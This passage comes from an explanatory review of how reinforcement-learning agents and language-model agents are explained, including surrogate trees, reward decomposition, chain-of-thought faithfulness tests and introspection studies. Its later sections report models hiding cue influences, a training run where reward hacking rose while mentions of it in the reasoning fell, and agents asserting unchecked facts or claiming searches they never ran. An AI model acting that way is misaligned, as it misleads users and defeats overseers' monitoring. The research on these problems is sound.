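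The weight for sampling a state is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the value of the state when the network acts minus the value of the worst available action. If turning right at the junction has a value of 9 and going straight has a value of 4, the junction gets a weight of 5. On a wide pavement, where keeping left has a value of 6.1 and keeping right 6.0, the weight is 0.1. Examples from the junction are therefore 50 times as likely to be sampled, so the tree uses more of its branches on states where the choice of action makes more difference to the value.

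| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (the maximum) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 (the maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (the maximum) | 21 |
| Make a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Weighting the examples made the trees much smaller. An older imitation method that treated all mistakes as equally bad needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapted VIPER to environments with several agents.

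While the network still controls the robot, the tree is a surrogate and may describe the network inaccurately. Letting the tree control the robot avoids this problem, because the tree is then the policy and its branches show exactly which conditions led to an action.

The simplified Pong tree scored perfectly in tests, but verification software found a starting position from which the paddle would move back and forth near the edge of the screen and could miss the ball. The network did not make this mistake, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have been wrong about that position. As a replacement for the network, however, the tree was easy to repair. Bastani and colleagues added one node at the top, and the software then proved that the tree would never lose.

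A copy can also perform well but explain the original poorly. Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor in which the best policy is to walk left and take an exit just before the end. A copy that always walks left matches this policy everywhere except at the exit, but it misses the reward. One that always walks right differs from the policy almost everywhere, yet collects nearly as large a reward at the other end. Bastani and colleagues judge copies by how much reward they lose, so they prefer the one that walks right. That is sensible for choosing a replacement, but anyone who used that copy to explain the original would get nearly every step wrong.

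### Training a readable policy from the start

Developers can also train a readable policy without first copying a network. Saulières found 54 papers on such policies, in six forms:

| Form of the policy | Papers | How the delivery robot's turn might look |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 20 | A top-level policy chooses "recharge", and a lower-level one steers to the charger |
| Rules | 12 | If the battery is low and a charger is to the right, turn right |
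| Decision tree | 10 | Battery below 20 per cent? Yes. Charger free? Yes. Turn right |
| Graph | 5 | The robot switches from "deliver" mode to "charge" mode when the battery falls below 20 per cent |
| Equation | 4 | The steering angle is a formula containing the battery level and the distance to the charger |
| Program | 3 | A short program with conditions and loops chooses each turn |

The total overstates how much work has gone into readability. Eight of the papers on hierarchies and four of those on trees did not focus on it. Researchers often use a hierarchy simply because it makes a long task easier to learn.

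Trees and programs are harder to train than networks. Training usually adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, but the answer to a yes-or-no test can't change gradually. One solution, published by Silva and colleagues in 2019, is to train a tree with tests that can be partly true, then convert them to yes-or-no tests. Saulières reports that these trees performed well compared with a simple neural network and were easier to interpret in a user study. Other researchers search through possible programs or equations and keep those that control the agent well.

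### Splitting the reward into parts

An agent can keep its neural networks and still give readable reasons if its developers divide up its reward. Normally, each of an agent's Q-values combines every type of reward in one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, instead give the agent a separate reward for each type of outcome. The agent learns a value Q_c for each type c and chooses the action with the highest total:

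Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

In a constructed example, the delivery robot has three types of reward. The battery reward penalises running flat, the delivery reward encourages prompt deliveries, and the energy reward penalises electricity use.

| | Battery | Delivery | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 8 | 2 | −1 | 9 |
| Go straight | −3 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| Difference | +11 | −7 | +1 | +5 |

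The bottom row is a reward difference explanation. Turning right is better for the battery and uses slightly less energy, but it is worse for the delivery.

A full list would be hard to follow with a dozen types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, the battery's advantage of 11 exceeds the only disadvantage, 7, so the explanation can leave out energy.

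The negative part shows why every advantage in the positive part is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of all those advantages except the smallest. Here the battery is the only advantage, so removing it leaves 0, and the delivery disadvantage of 7 exceeds that. The full explanation is that the robot turned right for the sake of its battery, even though this was worse for the delivery.

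If the battery's advantage were only 6.5, it would not outweigh the delivery's 7 on its own. The explanation would need both the battery and energy advantages, which would total 7.5.

These explanations depend on how the agent learns the separate values. An earlier method trained each value as though the agent would always act to maximise that one type of reward. The robot's delivery value, for example, would be learned as though it always put deliveries first, even though it often recharges. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way kept walking into a wall next to some treasure. Taking the treasure would end the game, and the agent's value for gold had been learned as though it could still collect gold first.

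Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this problem by first finding the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state s′. They then update every separate value on the assumption that the agent will take that action:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

They prove that each Q_c converges to the correct value for the best overall policy when the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, though in the grid game a version with simple networks came close to the correct values.

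They also used the method to examine agents that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Even near the landing pad, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are small bonuses and penalties that developers add to guide learning. Avoiding a crash, the outcome the developers wanted, had little influence. The agents landed safely, so a developer who only watched them would probably not have noticed this.

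Later work extends this idea to more kinds of agent and to the timing of rewards. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) applies it to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits an agent's expected reward by when it should arrive, and reports that existing Atari agents could learn to do this with little effect on their performance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains an action by the outcomes expected to follow it over time. From such an explanation, the delivery customer could learn both that the robot turned because of its battery and when it is expected to be charged.

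### How the displays affected users

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack, 14 times in all. The reward bars showed the agent's values for six types of outcome, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. One group saw these bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

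At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group that saw both displays scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who hadn't. The advantage for saliency maps was weaker and was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

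The two displays drew attention to different things. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die had seen saliency maps. Only eight people noticed that the agent put too much weight on the risk of damaging friendly forts, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent had learned its values while it was still trying random actions, which sometimes hit its own side. It no longer acted randomly, but its values still reflected those mistakes. By showing the values accurately, the bars let people see the error.

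Explanations were less useful for predicting the agent. Before each explanation, participants guessed which target the agent would attack, and their guesses did not improve over the session. At three of the decisions, people with both displays guessed worst and those with neither guessed best. Some participants said the amount of information confused them. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

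The game was much simpler than a real robot's work, and each person saw only 14 decisions. Even so, the study supports letting people ask for more detail instead of showing everything at once. The delivery customer probably needs only the minimal explanation, while the full bars could help an engineer find a fault in the robot's values.

### Whether to explain the network or replace it

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. It warns that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether anyone ever needs a black box for such decisions, and points out that most people who use machine learning never try to build an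 interpretable alternative.

Surrogates give another reason to take this argument seriously. If a tree performs as well as the network, the developers could let it control the robot, and whether it matched the network would no longer matter. If it performs much worse, it is a doubtful explanation, just as a policy graph would be. A surrogate is most useful between these cases, when it is accurate enough to inform an engineer but not good enough to control the robot.

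Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where a model typically makes one prediction at a time. Agents make long sequences of decisions, which may make readability harder to achieve. VIPER's trees matched their networks in three simple tasks and scored only about 4 per cent lower in the running task. However, Bastani and colleagues needed a good network to train each tree, and they gave the Pong tree a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, while its network worked from the screen. These results are from 2018 and do not establish how a readable policy would compare with a network in a robot that steers by camera today.

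Image input also limits what a readable policy can explain. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent readable policies for games assume a separate neural network identifies the objects on the screen. People can then read how the policy responds to an object but not why the network detected it, as with a BDI agent that relies on learned perception.

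Readable policies can also become too large for a person to understand. The same paper describes VIPER's deep trees as explainable but not interpretable, since software can always find the rules behind an action but a person couldn't work through the whole tree. The trees for Atari Pong were at most 16 levels deep, so an engineer could check one move by following no more than 16 conditions, but would have to understand all 769 nodes to learn how the agent plays in general.

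A developer can sometimes give up a little performance for a smaller tree. In Atari Pong, 127 nodes were enough to score 20 out of 21. Software can also check large trees more easily than networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far each of five game states could change before the policy chose a different move. With a 769-node tree, this took under three seconds per state. With a network, four states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes each, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

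Reward decomposition avoids large trees, but its explanations depend on how designers divide the reward. Suppose they split the robot's battery reward into "avoid getting stranded" and "protect the battery from wear", with advantages of 6 and 5. Neither alone outweighs the delivery's 7, so the minimal explanation now needs two reasons instead of one, even though the robot's total values and behaviour are the same. The labels may also mislead. If a reward called "safety" mostly measures speed, the explanation will give safety as the reason the robot slowed down. The agent does use these values to choose its actions, but the networks that calculate them are still opaque, so the engineer can see that turning right is worth 8 for the battery but not how the network calculated that value.

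Someone can read every branch of a policy without learning what an action was for. The rule "if the battery is below 20 per cent, turn right" gives the condition for turning, much as a policy graph does, but not the goal of reaching a charger. Reward decomposition comes closer, because it shows that the robot turned for the sake of its battery. A hierarchy can go further if its top-level policy chooses named subgoals. In three of the papers that Saulières reviewed, a planner arranges symbolic actions into a plan, and the agent learns a separate policy for carrying out each action. A delivery robot built this way could report that it was carrying out "recharge", as a BDI robot would, but the policy that steered it to the charger might still be an unreadable network.

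## Asking a language-model agent to explain itself

Anyone can ask a language-model agent why it took an action and get an answer in seconds, which isn't possible with a game-playing network. Suppose a large language model controls the delivery robot. At each junction, a program sends the model its instructions, the map, the battery reading and any messages from the depot, all as text. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as `turn_right`. When the customer asks about the turn, the program sends the question to the same model, which writes a reply. Because the decision and the explanation are both text from the same model, people easily assume that the explanation accounts for the decision.

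### Three kinds of self-explanation

A language-model agent can explain itself before it acts, after it acts, or by describing what is going on inside it.

| Self-explanation | At the junction | What would make it true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before acting | "The battery is at 12 per cent and the trip needs 15, so I should recharge first" | The model uses this text when it picks the command | The model would have turned right whatever it had written |
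| Answer to "why?", written afterwards | "I turned right because my battery was low" | The reply draws on the reading or reasoning that led to the turn | The model composes a reason that suits the turn |
| Report on an internal state | "I was already inclined to recharge before I read the depot's message" | The state existed, and it caused the report | The model writes what a person might say about their own mind |

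The chain of thought can be part of the decision because language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model gets round this limit by writing down an intermediate result and feeding it back in as input for the next step. If the robot's model writes "the trip needs 15 per cent", it can use that number later without working it out again, although it may not do so.

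When a language-model agent is asked to explain an earlier action, it generates its answer as new text. If its earlier reasoning is still in context, it may need nothing else to answer accurately. But some systems delete that reasoning before the next turn, so the model has only the readings and its own command, and must infer a reason much as an outside observer would. Cahlik (2025) proposes generating both the answer and its explanation from the same recorded reasoning, and found that models often copied partial decisions from that record into both, which at least gives the two a common source.

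Some commercial services hide the agent's chain of thought and show customers a summary that another model has written, so customers read an external explainer's account of the agent's reflexive explanation.

Reports on internal states are the hardest to check because there is no text to compare them with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, describes self-explaining language models as a continuation of the explanation system in MYCIN. But MYCIN read its explanations from a trace, and a language model keeps no equivalent.

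Fluent writing is not evidence that any of these explanations is true, because a model can learn from human writing what a good reason sounds like without being able to observe its own reasons. In 2023, a lawyer in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. When the lawyer asked for its source, ChatGPT wrote that it had double-checked and that the case was in well-known legal databases, which is much what a person who had just looked the case up would have written. But the case did not exist, and ChatGPT had not searched any database.

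### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can test a chain of thought without knowing everything that influenced a model, as long as they add one influence themselves. A disclosure experiment usually works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
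3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how often its reasoning mentions the cue's influence.

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. Across 13 reasoning tasks, the cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias. The others gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong option. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

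Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, do better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three of them on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. When a cue had influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a non-reasoning model from the same developer. In the other 41 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning omitted something that had changed the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also measured how often reasoning models disclosed the hints they used.

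A single disclosure rate can hide large differences between kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but reported fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to resolve the conflict in the text, while a helpful hint creates no such conflict. If delivery agents behave similarly, an engineer reading their explanations will learn much more about the messages that got in the robot's way than about those it followed without difficulty.

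The result also depends on which text the researchers read. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then a final answer, which often includes a short justification. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An influence acknowledged in the chain of thought may be missing from the answer, which is normally all the user sees.

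Disclosure rates need careful interpretation because models don't always give the same answer twice. In a constructed example, an engineer adds the message "Depot staff would go right here" to the robot's prompt. The robot turns right in 20 of 100 runs without the message and in 70 of 100 with it. If the engineer randomly pairs each run without the message with a run that has it, about 56 of the 100 pairs will show a switch from going straight to turning right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). But if both runs in each pair lacked the message, about 16 in 100 pairs would still show that switch (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). So in roughly 16 of the 56 pairs, the message may have made no difference, and reasoning that left it out would be accurate. The highest disclosure rate anyone could expect would then be about 70 per cent. Chance might account for some of DeepSeek-R1's omissions, but not for a rate of 1 mention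 in 426.

A bigger limitation of hint experiments is that someone has to plant the cue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for surprising behaviour in models' responses to a large collection of prompts, most of them from real conversations. They then had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, a model invented a file name when calling a tool because its instructions required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone designing a hint experiment would probably not have thought to plant that instruction. In reasoning models, the researchers found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, and some in which the chain of thought was unfaithful.

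Agents are more exposed to this problem than exam-takers because their prompts are long and full of instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results, any of which might change a decision. If the robot's reasoning never mentions a message from the depot, the engineer cannot conclude that the message had no effect. A mention is also weak evidence that the message mattered, because reasoning that lists everything in the prompt will include the real cause along with many things that made no difference.

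### Reasoning that a task requires

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model reached its output. Barez and colleagues looked at about 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that roughly a quarter treated it as a way of interpreting models. They also argue that the written reasoning can at best be a partial account, because a language model processes many pieces of information in parallel across its layers, while its reasoning is a single sequence of text.

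To test whether models depend on their written reasoning, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them in 2023, then checked whether the answer changed. Models could often still reach the correct answer, which suggests that they did not depend on the text, though how much they relied on it varied between models and tasks. An engineer could run the same test on the robot by changing "the battery is at 12 per cent" to "80 per cent" in its reasoning. If the robot still turns right towards the charger, it may not have relied on that sentence, or it may have noticed the conflict with the original reading and corrected it without saying so. That correction would be sensible, but the text would still be a poor record of the decision.

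The case for chain of thought rests on the limit to how much a model can compute before it writes something down. If a task exceeds that limit, the model has to write out intermediate results to succeed, so those results contain information about how it did the task. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025, distinguishing reasoning used for computation from reasoning used for rationalisation. They found that when models needed the reasoning to do something harmful, they struggled to hide it from a monitor without considerable help. The evaluator METR reached a similar conclusion that year after repeating the hint experiments with more complicated hints. A model can follow the hint "the answer is B" without mentioning it, but a hint that takes several steps to decode requires reasoning, which nearly always appeared in the text.

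At the junction, comparing 12 with 15 is easy enough for a model to do without writing anything, so its sentence about the battery may have played no part in its decision. If it is planning a round of 40 parcels, it will probably need to write out parts of the route, and an engineer can learn much more from that text. Even then, the text mainly shows how the model pursued a goal. The calculations might explain why the robot will visit Mill Lane before the station, but the preference for short routes over urgent parcels could have come from the model's training, and the model can act on that preference without writing it down.

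The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than the title of Barez and colleagues' paper suggests. Someone monitoring a robot can catch it planning to leave its delivery area if enough of the plan appears in the text. But the text can explain why the robot favours one customer only if it includes whatever determined that preference, and the argument from difficulty doesn't guarantee that it will.

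The argument also depends on how developers build their models. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which allows a model to do more computation before it writes anything. Hashim explains that such a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, so its reasoning could become harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write out much of its work on hard problems. But the next model may be able to do the same tasks without writing out its reasoning, so an engineer who replaces the robot's model cannot assume that the new model's written reasoning is as informative as the old one's.

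### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

The robot's model could correctly predict that it would recharge at 12 per cent just by reasoning that any sensible robot would, without any self-knowledge. To establish that a model has privileged access, an advantage in knowing its own workings, researchers have to show that it explains itself better than an outsider with the same evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the model may need suitable prompting or training before the advantage appears.

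In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. They trained one model to predict features of its own responses to imagined prompts, such as the second character it would write or which of two options it would choose. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. Llama 70B predicted its own responses correctly about 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted them correctly about 32 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions also shifted towards the new behaviour. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing.

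Predicting what one will do is not the same as explaining why. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closer to an explanation. It used existing research tools to work out facts about a model's internals, then trained models to state those facts in words. The training covered three kinds of explanation:

- what information a feature (a pattern of internal activity) encodes
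- how the output changes when someone replaces part of the model's internal activity
- how the output changes when someone removes part of the input

In all three, a model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the other model was more capable. For features, explainers also did better the more similar they were to the model they were explaining.

That correlation helps explain the result. Two models may represent the same idea with different patterns of numbers, so a model explaining another's features has to learn unfamiliar patterns, while a model explaining its own already uses them. An external explainer might gain much of this advantage by starting from a near-copy of the target. But the result shows only that a model can learn to describe its parts when someone points to them, whereas the delivery customer needs the robot to find the relevant part itself.

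Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested something nearer to spontaneous self-knowledge in 2025. The experiment relied on a technique for inserting a concept directly into a model's internal activity:

1. Record the model's activity while it processes a particular word, and subtract its average activity for other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents the concept.
2. Add those numbers to the model's activity while it answers an unrelated prompt.
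3. Tell the model that someone may have inserted a thought, and ask whether it notices one and what the thought is about.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. The model had to report the insertion before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

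In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the word's concept into Claude's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answers apparently drew on something about its earlier state, but the made-up reasons make such answers hard to use as explanations.

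Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. In late 2025, Hahami and colleagues reproduced the 20 per cent figure with Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, but the ability collapsed when they reworded the question or offered a list of possible concepts. The model could still classify how strongly they had inserted a concept, with up to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It seems to have detected a disturbance more reliably than it identified the cause.

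*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later study, by Song and colleagues in 2026, that found no sign of privileged access. Models tried to predict sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, and did no better for themselves than for other models. A model can guess the setting from unusually wild text, and so can anyone else who reads it.

The most relevant result for someone questioning an agent is that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage for self-explanation when models were asked which parts of the input mattered, though those models had been trained for that task. Together, the experiments make it plausible that language models have some access to their internal states, but they do not show that a deployed agent without special training can find the cause of its own decision better than another capable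 model reading the same transcript.

### How training shapes the explanation

A designer writes a BDI agent's reasons, but a language model's way of explaining itself comes from training, much of which serves other purposes. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models makes a language model's responses less faithful. A reward model scores responses, usually by how much people would like them, and developers then train the language model to get higher scores. A chain of thought that gives a professor's hunch as the reason for an answer may score lower than a confident argument for the same answer. If so, training would favour the argument even if nobody meant to reward concealment.

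Google reported a clear example of such pressure in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach to safety for that model, which includes not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The example came from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Google meant to penalise reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

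Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these changes over the course of the run:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up by 26 per cent |
| Terms related to hacking in its reasoning | Down by 61 per cent |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many hacks there were, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most hacks would still have left some trace in the reasoning, but the reasoning had become a much worse guide to how often they happened. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well.

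Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. This is one small run, and it does not establish how quickly a large model would change in the same way. It does show that developers can damage an explanation without noticing, since the reasoning reads just as well afterwards.

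Some models can also alter their reasoning on request. Cheng (2026), who drew attention to the Google figures, points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because no benchmark for it existed yet. A model with this ability could follow an operator's instruction to keep certain topics out of its reasoning. To avoid worrying customers, the robot's operator might tell the model not to discuss battery faults, and so remove the evidence an engineer would need.

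Developers can also train models to explain themselves accurately, by running experiments to find out what influenced an answer and rewarding explanations that match. The improvement may not carry over to situations unlike the training. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which one method produced a gain of 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour, using experiments on behaviour that nobody had planted. This training carried over better, and the models improved both at predicting the effect of edits on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training and at judging whether a planted hint had mattered.

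Training models to give open-ended explanations produced weaker and more mixed results. This gap is serious because an engineer who suspects the depot's message can ask the robot, "Would you have turned right without it?", but one who has no idea what went wrong needs the robot to mention the message unprompted.

### Which questions to put to the agent

How reliable a self-report is depends mostly on where the true answer is. The model can repeat an answer that is in the text it reads when acting, but it has to guess if the answer is in its weights. No experiment has compared all the kinds of question people ask about agents, so the order in this table, from best to worst, is an inference from the evidence above.

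| Question | What the robot's model can draw on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What will you do next? | A plan in its context, which it will read again as it acts | Something new happens, or the plan drops out of its context |
| Why did you believe the battery was low? | The sensor reading in its prompt | It cites a reading it ignored, or one that was wrong |
| What was the turn for? | Its instructions, and any goal it wrote down before turning | It supplies a likely purpose after the event |
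| Why not deliver first? | Its reasoning, if it compared the two | It never considered delivering, and makes the comparison only now |
| Why did charging matter more than the parcel? | A priority in its instructions | The priority came from training, and it writes a respectable reason for it |
| Which parts of your prompt mattered? | Little beyond the text itself | It leaves out hints, wording and order, which can all change its answer |
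| What happened inside you when you decided? | At best, a weak and unreliable sense of its internal state | It describes a human mind |

The table shows that a language-model agent is most dependable when it reports what is already on record, which an outsider could also read. It is least dependable about its inner workings, where only privileged access would help, though people might expect the opposite of a reflexive explainer. The agent is therefore useful as an explainer largely because it is convenient. It can find the relevant reading in a long transcript, put it in words that suit the customer and answer a follow-up question.

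When the model is asked for its goal also matters. If the program requires the model to state its goal before each command, the goal becomes part of the input the model uses to choose the command. If the program asks after the model has turned right, the answer also has to fit that turn. Stating the goal first does not guarantee that the goal drives the command, but it prevents the model from composing a reason to fit an action it has already taken.

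An engineer can easily check whether the robot's own account adds anything by removing it from the transcript, giving the rest to a different model of similar ability and asking why the robot turned. If both models give the same reason, the robot's account may still be correct, but an outside reader could have supplied it. If they differ, the engineer shouldn't prefer the robot's version just because it is in the first person. The engineer can instead test the claim on which they disagree, for instance by rerunning the junction without the message that only one of them mentioned.

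## Explaining a language-model agent from its records and internals

An external explainer of a language-model agent can use more than the agent's own account of what it did. Most systems keep an execution trace, which records the agent's actions, tool calls, observations and written reasoning in order. The explainer can turn this trace into a report, or rerun a model without parts of the trace to see which parts affected its output. With access to the network, it can also examine internal activity that does not appear in the model's text.

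### Turning a trace into a report

Traces are often too long to read comfortably, and some exceed 200,000 tokens. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) presents a method that condenses a trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative.

In a constructed example, a traveller asks a booking agent for a hotel room in Leeds on 3 May that is refundable and costs under £100. The agent searches a hotel site, which returns a free room at £85 and does not mention refunds. The agent writes "This room is refundable and within budget" and books it. The method would handle the trace like this:

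1. Normalise the trace. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and marks each item as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. This separates what the agent wrote from what the hotel site returned.
2. Split the goal into requirements that someone could check separately. Here they are a room in Leeds on 3 May, a price under £100 and a refundable booking.
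3. Extract commitments and evidence. For each requirement, a language model proposes whether the agent's next action treats it as settled. It also looks for internal evidence in the agent's own text and external evidence in the tool outputs, and must point to the exact place in the trace.
4. Check the pointers. Ordinary code discards any that lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of item. An optional check asks whether the cited text really implies the requirement.
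5. Label each requirement by comparing the agent's commitment with the evidence.
6. Write the narrative. A language model puts the report into plain words, under instructions to add nothing that the report does not contain.

The labels cover every combination:

| Agent acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Concordant |
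| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Concordant |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Concordant |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Concordant |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Mismatch |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Mismatch |

The agent acted as if all three requirements were settled when it booked the room. The hotel site's output supports the date and the price, but only the agent's own sentence supports "refundable". That requirement is therefore "self grounded", and the method counts it as concordant, meaning the agent's behaviour fits the evidence.

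The traveller could lose £85 because of this. If the agent had booked the room without writing anything about refunds, the label would have been "ungrounded", which counts as a mismatch. Writing down an unsupported claim therefore removes the warning. The optional check in step 4 doesn't help, because "This room is refundable" implies that the room is refundable.

An auditor who only counts mismatches would miss the error, but one who searches the report for "self grounded" would find it. Not every such label marks a fault, since an agent can properly calculate the price of two nights itself. But a hotel's refund policy is a fact about the outside world, so the agent needs a source for it. Training agents to produce fewer mismatches is also risky, because an agent could achieve that by asserting more.

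"Fully grounded" means only that the evidence was available. Even if the site had listed the room as refundable, the agent might have booked it because it came first in the search results.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 question-answering runs by three agents. For 32 of these runs, a person built a reference report by hand. The researchers scored each generated report by the share of the reference's requirements it got entirely right, counting the requirements at every step. The method averaged 0.816, while a language model that filled in the same report format in one go averaged 0.061.

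Much of this gap comes from the strict scoring, which counts a whole entry as wrong if one pointer is wrong. Both approaches also used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might fill in the format much better. The method did worst, at 0.644, on a public set of traces that mostly contain an agent's reasoning, without explicit tool calls.

People also rated the narratives against summaries that the same model had written directly from the trace. They gave positive overall ratings to 97 per cent of the narratives and 31 per cent of the direct summaries. Raters found most of the direct summaries (73 per cent) complete enough, but gave 46 per cent the lowest mark for faithfulness to the trace. A language-model judge and the human raters both assessed 23 of the direct summaries. The judge rated 83 per cent of these positively overall, compared with 22 per cent for the humans.

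"Faithful" here means accurate to the trace. If the model turned the robot right because of a depot message but wrote only about the robot's battery, a faithful report of the trace would repeat the wrong reason.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Attribution methods test influence more directly, by changing what a model reads and measuring how likely it then is to produce the same action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this in two stages. They first replay the run from the beginning, adding one component at a time, such as a user message or a tool result. The score for component Cᵢ is the change in the log-probability of the agent's actual action a:

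gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

With invented probabilities for the delivery robot, the result might look like this:

| Component added | Probability of `turn_right` | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and map | 0.10 | |
| Delivery address | 0.12 | 0.18 |
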